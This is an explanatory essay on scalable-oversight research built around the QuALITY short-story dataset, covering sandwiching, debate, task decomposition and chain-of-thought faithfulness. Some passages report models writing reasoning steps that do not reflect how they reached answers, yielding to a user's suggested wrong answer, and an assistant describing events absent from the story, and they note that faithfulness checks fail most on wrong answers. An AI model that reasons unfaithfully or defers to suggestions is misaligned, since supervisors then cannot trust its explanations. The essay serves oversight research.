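# Long-context language models and short stories as a test of task decomposition

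## Why short stories were used to test supervision

Since the early 2020s, researchers in AI safety have used questions about short texts, many of them science-fiction stories, to test methods for supervising AI systems that are stronger than their supervisors. Usually, someone who has not read a story answers a question about it with help from people or AI models that have, and the experimenter compares the answer with the correct one. The unread story represents whatever a future supervisor will be unable to take in or follow. Using a story this way made sense when a few thousand words were more than most language models could process. Leading models in 2026 can take in a couple of hundred such stories at once, so experimenters who want a reader to have only a partial view must now restrict what it sees. How much these experiments can still establish depends a good deal on why researchers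 chose stories.

### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly by having people score their answers, then training the models to give more answers like those that scored well. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards answers that merely look good. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, set aside the board game Go as a case without this problem, because the rules determine who won even when programs play far better than any person. No such rules determine whether medical advice is good. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on a great deal of medical text, yet it tended to answer questions about illness like a random internet user. How could someone with no medical training get the best advice out of it, or know that they had?

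Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and they use the same name for methods meant to let a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger AI accurately. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with a 2016 definition, which concerns a shortage of human attention rather than ability. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge. The judge is the person or model that gives the final answer, usually with less information or ability than its helpers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that such methods might not scale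 to superhuman systems, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading lab using one in production.

Factored cognition is a research programme based on the hypothesis that many workers can complete a hard task together even if each sees only a small part of it. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that ran early experiments on the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look something up but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person also gets 100 assistants, each a copy of the person with their own fifteen minutes, who work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each assistant has 100 more assistants, the tree holds 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thought, more than a working year, although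 nobody has thought for more than fifteen minutes. Whether they can answer a question about physics together depends on decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. Decomposition could help with supervision because a person who cannot judge a finished answer may still be able to check the steps one at a time, a link that Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer makes explicitly. A long text is convenient for testing this because the obvious way to split the work is to give each worker a page.

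### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words or whole words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says a token of English text averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both the text it reads and its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory.

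A story of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words long. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so users had to give it the story in pieces. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, has a window of one million tokens. Anthropic cautions that accuracy and recall fall as the amount of text grows, but the same story fills only 0.5% of this window.

### Building QuALITY

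Most of the stories in this line of research come from one dataset, QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"). *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) addresses a gap in reading tests and does not mention supervising AI. The best language models of the time could handle a few hundred words, and existing tests mostly used passages of about that length. The team at New York University collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts averaging 5,159 tokens. Three-quarters of the questions concern fiction from the online library Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest concern magazine articles and other non-fiction. The team cut texts off at 6,000 words, and about 40% of the Gutenberg texts ran longer, so some of the stories stop before their endings.

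An earlier dataset of questions about whole books and film scripts had saved money by letting people write questions from summaries. Pang and colleagues instead paid 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or work experience in literature or teaching, to read the full texts. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four options. Three to five other people then read the text without a time limit, answered all twenty questions and marked any that seemed ambiguous or unanswerable.

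Five more people did a speed check on each question. They read the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that careful readers answered correctly and most hurried readers missed, which discouraged questions that a quick search could answer.

The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the dataset, that most hurried readers missed. The often-repeated figure that only about half the questions are answerable under time pressure comes from this subset. Hurried readers got 39.5% right in the first round of collection and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had become better at searching, so whether a question is in the hard subset may depend partly on when readers tried it.

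Pang and colleagues then measured how well people and the models of 2021 did on the finished set:

| Reader | All questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| People who read the whole text (majority of three) | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| Best baseline model, with up to 300 words of excerpts | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| The same type of model, with only the question and options | 43.3% | 38.2% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% |

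The baseline model could take only 512 tokens, about a tenth of an average text, so a separate retrieval program first picked out the sentences that best matched the question. Those excerpts added just 12 points to what the model managed with no text at all. Models with longer windows did worse still, at under 40%. (They have improved a great deal: NYU MLL's *QuALITY* leaderboard shows 83.1% for the top system as of September 2024.)

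The team also had the retrieval program search with the correct answer instead of the question, which no real system could do. Accuracy rose to 78.3% at best. Pang and colleagues took the remaining 15-point gap as a sign that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. That seems a bit strong. The models given the excerpts were weak at reading comprehension, which may explain some of the gap, and the careful human readers rated only 26.1% of hard questions as needing a third of the text or more, though they rated 81.3% as needing at least a long paragraph or two.

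### What oversight researchers saw in it

A test of supervision needs a task that the supervisor cannot do alone but that someone else can mark. For most interesting tasks, marking is the hard part because it takes specialists, and specialists disagree. QuALITY came with answers to its questions, and people who read the whole text agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time. Anyone who doubted an answer could check it by reading the story for half an hour.

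An experimenter could create an ignorant supervisor just as easily, by withholding the text from an ordinary competent reader. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) hid it except for the quotations that debaters chose to show. Ought had already tried something similar with film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), where each judge saw one step of an argument and experts who had read the whole text supplied the true answers.

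This kind of design is called sandwiching. It tests a supervision method on tasks that experts can do but the supervisor cannot. Cotra proposed placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. If a method passes this test on many tasks, there is some reason to trust it later on tasks where no experts exist. One reader replied to Cotra that an easy way to create the less capable group is to take people who could do the task and give them too little time or withhold relevant facts.

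Bowman and colleagues applied this design to QuALITY, using its answer key in place of experts. Participants had five minutes per question, for stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and could chat with an AI assistant that had the full text in its context window. They answered 48.6% of questions correctly alone and 76.8% with the model. The model alone answered 59.2% correctly, or 66.9% with the best prompting. Its accuracy was between that of participants working alone and that of untimed readers, who scored 93.5%, as the design requires.

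Two details weaken the result somewhat. Participants learned the right answer after each question, feedback that a supervisor of a superhuman system would not get. The team also excluded one of the five participants, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who was barely constrained by the five-minute limit and scored 89% without help.

### One question from the dataset

Conover (1944), in *The Soul Eaters*, tells of Dennis Brooke, a space-patrol captain. One of the QuALITY questions about him, which Bowman and colleagues reproduce, concerns his night in the Jovian Chamber, a pleasure room on Venus where drugs let a guest live as an emperor until morning. What, apart from the money, did that night cost him? In shortened form, the options are:

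- (A) The private rooms were full and he could not get a refund.
- (B) He missed a call to help catch a space pirate, and a Martian robbed him.
- (C) He missed the call, his employer disciplined him, and he lost his girlfriend.
- (D) The drugs were addictive and he ended up in rehab.

Options B and C begin with the same claim, so an experienced test-taker who has never seen the story might guess that the shared claim is true and choose between the two at random. Such clues may partly explain why a model could score 43.3% with no text.

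A search box helps more. Searching for "Jovian Chamber" leads to a few paragraphs near the start, where the reader learns that Dennis was in the Chamber when he should have been on duty, the pirate escaped, the patrol grounded Dennis, and Marla, his fiancée, left him, so the answer is C. But searching for "Martian" leads to a brawl soon afterwards, where a young Martian attacks Dennis without warning. Nobody robs Dennis, and the patrol has already grounded him by then, but a reader with 40 seconds could easily miss both points and choose B.

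The participant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment also had the assistant, whose answers varied in quality. It correctly explained that Dennis had neglected his duties and let the pirate get away, but the quotation it gave as support was about Marla's letter and a dancer and didn't mention the Chamber. When asked whether Dennis gets mugged, it said yes and described a space battle with no mugging in it. It also called the drugs highly addictive, although Conover's description of the Chamber doesn't mention addiction. The participant worked through the options one by one and picked C.

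Claims about what happens in the story are fairly easy to check this way, because the person can find the relevant sentence, but claims about what never happens are much harder. "Nobody robs Dennis" depends on every page, so a person who cannot read them all has to trust the helper or divide the pages among several workers. If each worker had one page, the worker with the opening could answer C unaided, while the worker with the brawl could truthfully report that a Martian attacks Dennis. Somebody would still have to combine the two reports to work out that the attack came after the punishment.

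## What makes a text a test of decomposition

Suppose that workers who each read one page of *The Soul Eaters* combine their reports and choose C. This could be interesting because the group might be able to answer questions that a single reader of the whole story gets wrong. It could also be interesting even if the single reader does better, because someone who has never read the story can see how the group reached its answer and check it piece by piece. The same story can be a good test of one of these benefits without testing the other at all.

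### Capability and supervision

In a capability test, a group that divides the work has to outscore the best single reader available, who gets the whole text. A supervision test measures whether a weaker party can reach or check the right answer through small steps, and that party only has to do better than it would alone. It doesn't matter much if a strong reader would have scored higher, because researchers want the method for cases where nobody can tell whether the strong reader is right.

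When models could hold only a tenth of a story, QuALITY could test both capability and supervision. Once a model can read the whole story and get nearly every question right, QuALITY no longer works as a capability test, because the workers have almost no mistakes to fix. It may still work as a supervision test, because a judge who hasn't read the story has to decide whether to believe the model's claim that nobody robs Dennis.

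Whether the supervision test survives depends on what the judge does with the help. Imagine a helper that is right on 95 questions out of 100, and a judge who accepts every answer. The judge scores 95% without checking anything, and would accept wrong answers just as readily from a helper that set out to mislead. So the experimenter needs some wrong answers for the judge to catch. As models get better at short stories their honest mistakes become rare, and the experimenter has to supply the wrong answers, for example by telling a helper to argue for one. (The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment must have done more than copy, as they scored higher than their assistant did by itself.)

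### Measuring the two

Whole-text accuracy is how often a single reader given the entire text answers correctly. No-text accuracy is how often the same reader answers correctly from the question and options alone. Assisted accuracy is the score of whatever arrangement the experimenter is trying out, such as a group of workers with a page each. The gap recovered is then the share of the distance between no-text and whole-text accuracy that the arrangement makes up:

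gap recovered = (assisted − no-text) / (whole-text − no-text)

Here is an invented example, with the same divided workers set against a strong single reader and a weak one:

| | Strong single reader | Weak single reader |
|---|---|---|
| No-text accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Whole-text accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Divided workers | 80% | 80% |
| Gap recovered | 67% | 300% |
| Divided workers minus single reader | −15 points | +20 points |

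Against the strong reader, the workers recover 30 of a possible 45 points, or 67%. That is a decent result as a measure of how much a judge can learn about a story through other people's notes, but it doesn't justify dividing the story, because division lowers the score by 15 points. Against the weak reader, the workers' 80% is a 20-point gain. The share of the gap recovered is no longer useful here, because the workers have passed the score that counts as full marks, and it is also very sensitive to small errors. If the weak reader had scored 57% instead of 60%, the gap recovered would jump from 300% to 429%, while the plain difference would rise only from 20 points to 23.

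The single reader should also get as many attempts as there are workers. Ten workers use a model ten times, so an experimenter who gives the single reader one attempt may credit division with the benefit of extra attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) discusses an example from Choi and colleagues' 2025 study of debate. Over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, five debating copies averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote among five copies that never communicated averaged 74.7%. Debate beat a single attempt by more than four points, but it scored about three points lower than a vote among the same number of copies.

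### What an ideal reader would gain

Dividing a text among workers can never help a perfect reader, as Tran and Kiela (2026) prove in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single reader can see, and M the messages that workers write after reading parts of C. Given any rule for getting from M to an answer, a reader who has C could write the same messages, apply the same rule and be right exactly as often. So the lowest error rate possible with C is never higher than the lowest possible with M. In information theory, this is written I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means that the messages contain no more information about the answer than C does.

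Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every worker has read the same story, discussion cannot add information about the answer that the story lacks. Discussion can add information only when workers have different evidence, and even then they have to pass it on and understand it. Copies of a model that have all read the same story may still do better after discussion, but only because it gives them more computation.

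Real readers miss things, however, and Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing C with a damaged version of it. The guarantee then disappears, because good notes on the full text can contain more information than a poor reading of it. They tested this with Qwen3-30B, a small open model, on questions that require chaining four facts together. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single reader still did better than a chain of workers, but at 70% the chain was clearly better.

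*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), however, proves something close to the factored cognition hypothesis for models that can call copies of themselves. Any computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and each copy can need exponentially less context than a single undivided run. This guarantees that a suitable division exists, but not that a model will find it or that the copies will carry it out without mistakes. In practice, whether splitting the work helps depends on how much a single reader loses by taking in too much at once and how much a group loses by dividing the task.

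### The noise framework

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the most complete account of those losses. In their setup, a program cuts a long text into consecutive chunks of about equal length. Each worker model reads one chunk and writes a short output, and a manager model combines the outputs into an answer. They distinguish three sources of error:

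- Task noise comes from dependence between chunks, when the answer requires connections that no worker can see.
- Model noise is confusion that grows with the length of the input.
- Aggregator noise comes from a manager that combines good partial answers badly.

One of their tasks, for example, is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has 3, 8 and 9 and another has 5, 7 and 12, so the right answer is 5. If both workers follow the original instruction, they report 8 and 7, and no manager can recover the answer. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 3, 8, 5 and 7 and can find the 5, though it may still make a mistake. So how well a task divides depends partly on what the workers have to report. For this reason, a third model, the planner, rewrites the instructions in most of the experiments.

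The formal version compares four scores. The first is the score of the true answer. The others come from the best possible manager with ideal worker outputs, from the actual manager with ideal outputs, and from the actual manager with the outputs that the workers really produce. Each loss is a ratio between neighbouring scores:

- task fidelity = best manager with ideal outputs / true answer
- aggregator fidelity = actual manager with ideal outputs / best manager with ideal outputs
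- model fidelity = actual manager with actual outputs / actual manager with ideal outputs

When the three ratios are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, which leaves the score of the whole system as a share of the ideal. The invented workers above would score about 80% if their task fidelity were 0.90, their aggregator fidelity 0.95 and their model fidelity 0.94. Xu and colleagues define each loss as the negative logarithm of the fidelity, so that the losses add:

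total loss = task loss + aggregator loss + model loss

They then predict when dividing a task will help. Division makes no difference if the task has little noise of any kind. If dependence between chunks is the main problem, divided workers stay below the best possible score however good the models are. Division should do better than a single reader when the single reader's confusion is the main problem. Their main proposition assumes that a single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, while each chunk adds at most a fixed amount to the divided system's loss. The divided system's loss then grows at most linearly, so beyond some length it is smaller than the single reader's, even if the workers are weaker models.

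The proposition doesn't specify the threshold. Its main assumption also can't hold indefinitely for multiple-choice questions, because a reader who guesses among four options is still right a quarter of the time, which caps the loss. The proposition is probably best read as describing a range of lengths over which single readers rapidly get worse.

The experiments used models from 2024 and six tasks. The table compares one model reading about 128,000 tokens with the same text split among workers, at the chunk size that scored best. Scores are out of 1, but the measure differs by task.

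| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, divided | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Four-option questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

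The last row fits the prediction about dependence between chunks. To identify the speaker, a reader has to follow how the characters deal with each other over the whole script, and Llama's score fell to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. On the number task, by contrast, both of the weaker models in the table scored well above the stronger GPT-4o once they divided the work. GPT-4o scored 0.33 when it read the full list in one pass.

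Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Picking the best of several chunk sizes after the fact inflates the measured benefit of division, and Llama's scores on the four-option questions range from 0.15 to 0.46 with no clear pattern, so some of that gain may be luck. Xu and colleagues class looking up a value as a task with negligible noise. That is true of GPT-4o, which got everything right at every length, but hardly of Llama, which fell to 0.15. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe the three losses directly. Scores rose when they replaced simple hand-written instructions with the planner's, and they attribute this to lower aggregator noise. But the planner also changes what the workers report, which is partly task noise by their own definitions.

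### Why short texts favour the single reader

On this account, dividing a text beats reading it whole only if the single reader's loss is greater than the task, aggregator and model losses combined. None of those three can be negative, so division can gain at most what the single reader was losing, which is very little on a short text. If the single reader has 95% accuracy on the whole text, division can add at most five percentage points. Some of the missed questions will be ambiguous or require difficult inferences, and these are no easier for a worker with less of the story. Task loss needn't shrink with the text, because the end of a story can depend on its beginning just as much at 5,000 tokens as at 100,000.

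The measurements from Xu and colleagues fit this. On the number task, GPT-4o scored 67% with lists of 1,000 tokens and 69% with lists of 8,000, so its accuracy did not fall over a range that includes the length of a typical QuALITY story. A shorter input would not obviously have helped with the roughly one-third of questions it missed at both lengths. For the long question-answering and summary tasks, the best chunks were between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, so a worker in the best-performing arrangement could have received most or all of a short story in one chunk.

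A weak enough model does become inaccurate on a short text. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, looked up values perfectly at 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 88% at 8,000 and 24% at 32,000. An experimenter could still run the capability test with a model like that, but beating it would be little evidence about whether the best models need to divide anything.

With newer models, decomposition still seems to help only above a certain text length, though that length has changed. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model's context window and let the model write code that searches it, splits it and sends pieces to further copies of a model. With GPT-5, this consistently beat a single pass once texts were longer than about 16,000 tokens, three times the length of the average QuALITY text. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026)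 covers a broader set of tasks and finds that the same method often does worse than a single pass on texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, or 25 times the QuALITY average. The thresholds probably differ so much because the tasks do.

The kind of question matters at least as much as the length of the text. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries in a list of 32,000 tokens. The list took up barely an eighth of GPT-5's context window, but the model scored only 0.1 out of 100 in a single pass. With recursive calls, it scored 58. Someone could presumably write such questions about a short story, but few readers would naturally ask them.

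Dividing a task may also have a benefit unrelated to length, which the noise framework leaves out. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets aside the length advantage and still finds that models handle unfamiliar problems better if they learn from isolated subproblems. The complete sequence contains shortcuts that happen to work in training, and a model that never sees them can't learn to rely on them. Hiding part of the input could therefore help even when all of it would fit easily in the context window.

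### Whether the steps are the real reasons

A supervisor can judge an answer by checking its steps only if the answer depends on those steps. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. But a model can reach its answer another way and produce steps that only look convincing. Researchers call reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

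Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether breaking questions up would help. They used an assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The questions were short and came with no long text, so the context window played no part. One of them asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three methods:

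- With chain of thought, the model reasoned freely and then answered.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answered them in one continuous text.
- With factored decomposition, it wrote the subquestions but answered each one in a fresh context without the original question. It then filled those answers into any later subquestions that needed them, and repeated this until it could answer the original.

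Two of the measures came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step to see how early the model would give its final answer. In the second, they put a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there and counted how often the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, it probably didn't depend on the steps. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention this suggestion in its reasoning, so if its accuracy fell, the written steps had left out something that influenced the answer.

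| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

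Writing subquestions alone made planted mistakes affect the model's answer about three times as often. It didn't protect against the user's suggestion, and if anything made the model more susceptible to it. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence, which makes sense, since a suggestion can't affect an answer if the model never sees it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies much the same idea by letting a model consult a copy of itself that lacks the biasing information.

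Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, a problem much like dependence between chunks. In terms of capability, this result counts against dividing the task, but a supervisor might still accept the lower accuracy in exchange for steps that are worth checking. However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model and could not observe its actual reasoning, so all their measures are indirect.

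*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) later found a similar trade-off in a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to judge whether 100 pieces of text were positive or negative. When prompted to break down the evidence one piece at a time, the model scored higher on a measure of how much its answer needed each step (20.6%, up from 11.9%). But its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, a much larger loss than the four points in the earlier work.

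Other studies question the measures themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) finds that more accurate models score as less faithful, and cautions against inferring faithfulness from how often answers change. A model that can answer an easy question without any steps will look unfaithful even if its steps are sound. Some of the apparent benefit of decomposition might therefore come from making the model worse at the questions. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because *RFEval* (2026) finds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. *RFEval* also finds that reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train models to reason, can make reasoning less faithful. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones when the prompt contained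 a hint from the user.

The most awkward result for supervision is in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), which checked automatic measures of faithfulness against human annotations. It scored each measure on how reliably it ranked unfaithful explanations above faithful ones, where 0.5 is chance. When the model's answer was correct, measures based on its behaviour scored between 0.63 and 0.67. When the answer was wrong, none of these measures was detectably better than chance, although 69% of the unfaithful explanations came with wrong answers. A language model asked to read the explanations did better, but it too fell from 0.83 on correct answers to 0.68 on wrong ones. These scores concern individual explanations, so they don't overturn the average differences between methods that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. But a supervisor deciding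 whether to trust a particular answer has to judge its explanation, and these measures work worst when the answer is wrong.

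## Do short stories still leave room for decomposition?

Dividing a story among workers can improve accuracy only on questions that a single reader would get wrong, so the room left for decomposition on QuALITY depends on how many questions current models still miss when they have the whole text. For supervision, it also matters whether anyone can tell which answers are wrong. Models have clearly improved a great deal since 2021, but their scores are harder to compare than they seem, partly because a model may not understand a story even when the whole text fits in its context window.

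### When the stories began to fit

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a context window of 1,024 tokens. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, traces how that limit doubled with each generation up to GPT-4 and then grew much faster. The table compares these limits with the length of an average QuALITY text:

| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) | Average QuALITY texts it can hold |
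|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 4,096 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | about 100,000 | about 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | about 190 |

The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. In the standard design, a model compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Many newer models use methods that need less computation in some of their layers, and a few developers now advertise context windows of 10 million or even 100 million tokens. The longest text in QuALITY has 7,759 tokens, so GPT-4 was the first model in this line that could fit every text in the dataset, though the longest left only about 430 tokens for the question and answer.

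A context window long enough for the whole text didn't guarantee good answers. Pang and colleagues tested a model in 2021 called LED, whose window of 16,384 tokens was three times the length of an average story, yet it did worse than another model that was given no text. LED was at a slight disadvantage, because the team shortened some inputs to fit the computer's memory. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment is a clearer example, since it had the full story in its window but missed about a third of the questions even with the best prompting.

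The same is true of much newer models. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 documents of 10,000 tokens, or 1% of its window. The model scored 95% on RULER, which mostly tests finding facts hidden in a long text, but only 72% on OOLONG-synth, which requires classifying many separate entries and then answering questions about the totals. The documents fitted equally well in both tests, though the OOLONG-synth score is rough because it comes from only 30 questions.

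### Scores on the stories

The most detailed source for a recent QuALITY score is Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (a different Xu from the one behind the noise framework). They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on questions from the hard subset. The table compares GPT-5-mini's score with those of the 2021 models with the longest context windows and of people who read the whole text. All the questions have four options.

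| Reader | Date | Number of questions | All questions | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, 4,096-token window | 2021 | 2,128 (1,044 hard) | 39.5% | 35.3% |
| LED-large, 16,384-token window | 2021 | 2,128 (1,044 hard) | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, most common of 20 answers | 2025–26 | 180, all hard | – | 80.6% |
| Careful human readers, majority of three | 2021 | 367 | 93.5% | 89.1% |

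GPT-5-mini's score is more than twice the 2021 models' scores on the hard subset. The results aren't fully comparable, though, because GPT-5-mini had 20 attempts at each question and the older models had one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also don't describe how GPT-5-mini received the stories. If it had to follow a link to some of them, its accuracy with the text in its context window could be higher than 80.6%. But the researchers acknowledge that it may have seen the questions in training, which would inflate the score.

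Sampling error adds about six points either way, so the true figure for hard questions in general could be from 75% to 86%. The human figure is also uncertain, because Pang and colleagues' careful readers answered 367 questions, and their scores on the hard and easy subsets imply that only about 160 of those were hard. The 8.5-point difference between these readers and GPT-5-mini therefore has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points. GPT-5-mini was probably still worse than a careful person, but perhaps not by much.

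Other researchers already consider QuALITY too easy for some purposes. *PEEK* (2026) tests whether a model that answers many questions about one long text benefits from keeping a compact map of it. The team tried QuALITY but dropped it because a model can reread the whole text for each question and answer in one pass. They also report that even small models answer more than 70% of the questions correctly.

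### What the human raters did

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues wanted to know whether people and AI together could do better than either alone, which would be useful for oversight if they make different mistakes. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, including 300 from QuALITY's hard subset. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and several of the 420 paid raters, who were not subject experts, answered it separately. The researchers used 40% of the questions to adjust their methods and the rest for testing, including 180 from QuALITY.

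On those 180, the raters' majority answer was right 61.1% of the time, with a sampling error of about seven points. Individual raters were right 51.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini's 19-point lead over the majority is too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean that people are worse at understanding stories. The raters received either the article or a link to it, and could read all of it. They could also search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI.

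They were short of time. They had an hour for up to 17 questions, and a red border appeared on the screen once they had spent ten minutes on one. Over all the datasets, they averaged about three minutes per question, far less than it takes to read a QuALITY story. Many of them must have skimmed or searched, which the writers of the hard questions had tried to defeat. Their 51.5% score is close to that of Bowman and colleagues' participants, who worked alone under a five-minute limit.

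The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Majority of raters right | Majority of raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini right | 94 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini wrong | 16 | 19 |

Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or GPT-5-mini would get 161 questions right, or 89.4%, about the same as Pang and colleagues' careful readers. The raters, though hurried, were right on 16 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, but those questions were hard to identify. The researchers tried several rules that compared how confident each side was. When the raters' answers were combined by majority vote, none of these rules beat GPT-5-mini's 80.6% on QuALITY.

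### A gain of four questions

The same researchers then tried decomposition directly on the 30 QuALITY questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, 16 of which were in the test portion. GPT-5-mini split each question into about seven subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A person had to answer every subtask rated below 0.8 and could also change GPT-5-mini's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a final answer. The researchers call this method subtask delegation and report that it raised accuracy on QuALITY by 25 points, its largest gain on any dataset.

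| Method | Correct out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 6 | 37.5% |
| Raters shown GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers | 9 | 56.2% |
| Subtask delegation | 10 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 10 | 62.5% |

The 25-point improvement over hurried raters is a difference of four questions. There was no improvement over GPT-5-mini, which got just as many right without splitting the questions. Picking the correct answer whenever either the divided or undivided version had it would have scored 12 out of 16, so splitting the questions must have corrected two of GPT-5-mini's mistakes and introduced two new ones.

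Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that decomposition helped by focusing attention on the relevant parts of the story. A simpler explanation is that it replaced the raters' answers with GPT-5-mini's. Only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people, or one of about 208 subtasks for 30 questions. GPT-5-mini did have an advantage when it worked without decomposition, because its answer came from a vote among 20 attempts. But with 16 questions, the experiment could hardly have detected a real benefit or harm from splitting them.

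The result is more worrying for supervision. The researchers picked these questions because GPT-5-mini was unsure of the answers. After splitting them into subtasks, the model was confident about almost every subtask but still got six of the 16 final answers wrong. Some of the mistakes may have come from asking the wrong subquestions or combining good answers badly, and a person who only answers the doubtful subtasks is unlikely to notice either problem. With a stricter threshold than 0.8, people might have received more subtasks, but that wouldn't have helped if the subtasks were badly chosen.

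Showing raters the two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, helped on ten of the 30 low-confidence questions, where the majority chose a correct suggestion and raters without help had answered incorrectly. People can search a long story much faster when they have a specific claim to look for. On seven other questions, one of the suggestions was correct but the majority still chose something else, apparently because they had already made up their minds. The larger problem was that raters trusted the suggestions too much. Across all the datasets in this part of the study, they followed 77% of GPT-5-mini's suggestions when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

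### Whether QuALITY is saturated

Researchers often call a benchmark saturated once models do so well on it that it stops being informative. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more precisely, using two conditions. The top models' scores must be too close to tell apart statistically, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may later get scores that can be told apart again.

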